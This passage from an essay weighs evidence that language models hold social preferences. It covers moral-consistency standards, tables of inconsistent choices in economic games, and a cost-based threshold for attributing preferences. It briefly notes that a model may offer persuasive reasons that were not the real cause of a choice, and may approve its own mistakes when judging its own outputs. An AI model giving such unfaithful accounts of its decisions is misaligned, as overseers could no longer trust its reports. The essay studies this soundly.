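Some inconsistency may even be desirable. In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each has justified exceptions. They would let a model be inconsistent if it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason transparent. They criticise recent benchmarks for treating consistency as always good.

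Their rule would probably treat the inconsistencies in these games as follows:

| Inconsistency | Possible reason | Would the rule excuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to a passive recipient but not to a partner who never contributes | Returning favours | Yes, if the player says so |
| Offers a co-author more than a stranger | The co-author helped earn the money | Yes, if the player says so |
| Cooperates until the last round, then defects | Cooperation no longer pays | Doubtful, because the reason is selfish |
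| Shares when the payoffs are visible but avoids looking them up | Keeping the money without feeling selfish | No |
| Gives less when "keep" comes before "share" in the list | None | No |
| Contradicts itself when the prompt states the same prices differently | None | No |

The difference Abels and colleagues found between passive recipients and partners is harder to classify, because returning favours probably doesn't fully explain it.

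Stenseke and colleagues ask how models *should* behave, which is different from asking what their behaviour is evidence of. A model may have no good reason to react to the order of a list but still care about the recipient, just as a tired person may tick the first box on a form about something she cares about. A model can also give an excellent reason for an exception because it has learned what good reasons sound like. Buckner points out that a justification doesn't have to mention what caused the decision.

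Researchers can check a model's stated reason by testing what it predicts. If the stated reason for giving little is that the partner never contributed, the model should give more to a partner who does, including in a game that is new to it. If it doesn't, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

### What the attribution is for

How much evidence we should ask for also depends on why we want to know whether a model has a social preference.

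To predict a model's choices, we need only a description that works in the situations we care about. A model that follows a memorised rule such as "give half" is as predictable as one with a real concern for others, as long as it stays in games where the rule applies. The main risk is that we generalise from its behaviour as we would from a person's. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which people predicted how an agent would do on one task from how it had done on another, and they predicted well when the agent was human but poorly when it was a language model.

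Someone who lets a model distribute a relief fund can reasonably demand more consistency than people show in economic games. We already demand it of people in such jobs. A private donor may give to one beggar and not the next, but an official who pays one family and turns away another in the same position has done the job badly. She may still care about both families, and a fixed formula would treat them equally without caring about either. A model can likewise be too inconsistent for the job and still have a social preference.

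Consistency isn't enough for a delegate either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) point out in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that many automated systems rely on a model to evaluate its own outputs without an outside check. If the model evaluates its outputs by the same mistaken standard it used to produce them, it will approve its own mistakes.

An explanation of a model's behaviour has to identify the cause. If a model gave half because half is the usual answer, the explanation that it gave half out of concern for the recipient is false, even though it predicts the same gift. A new game in which the two causes would lead to different gifts, or an intervention on the model's internals, is more useful for finding the cause than more consistency in familiar games.

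A model's social preferences could be relevant to whether we owe it moral consideration, on theories that give weight to what an agent wants, but they wouldn't settle the question by themselves. The consistency required here may be fairly low. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) calls for only basic consistency in a model's self-reports. If a model answers "no" to "Can you feel pain?" and "yes" to "Are you able to feel pain?", its reports lose much of their value. But reports that contradict each other across contexts could each be true in their own context.

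The cost of being wrong differs between these purposes as well. It makes sense to act as if a model has a social preference when the probability is above this threshold:

cost of wrongly assuming it ÷ (cost of wrongly assuming it + cost of wrongly denying it)

Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent probability that the model has the preference. When we are deciding whether to take a small precaution on the model's behalf, wrongly denying the preference might be nine times as bad as wrongly assuming it. The threshold would then be 10 percent, so we should take the precaution. But if we are deciding whether to rely on the model's concern for others when nobody can check its work, and wrongly assuming the preference would be nine times as bad as wrongly denying it, the threshold is 90 percent and we shouldn't rely on it.
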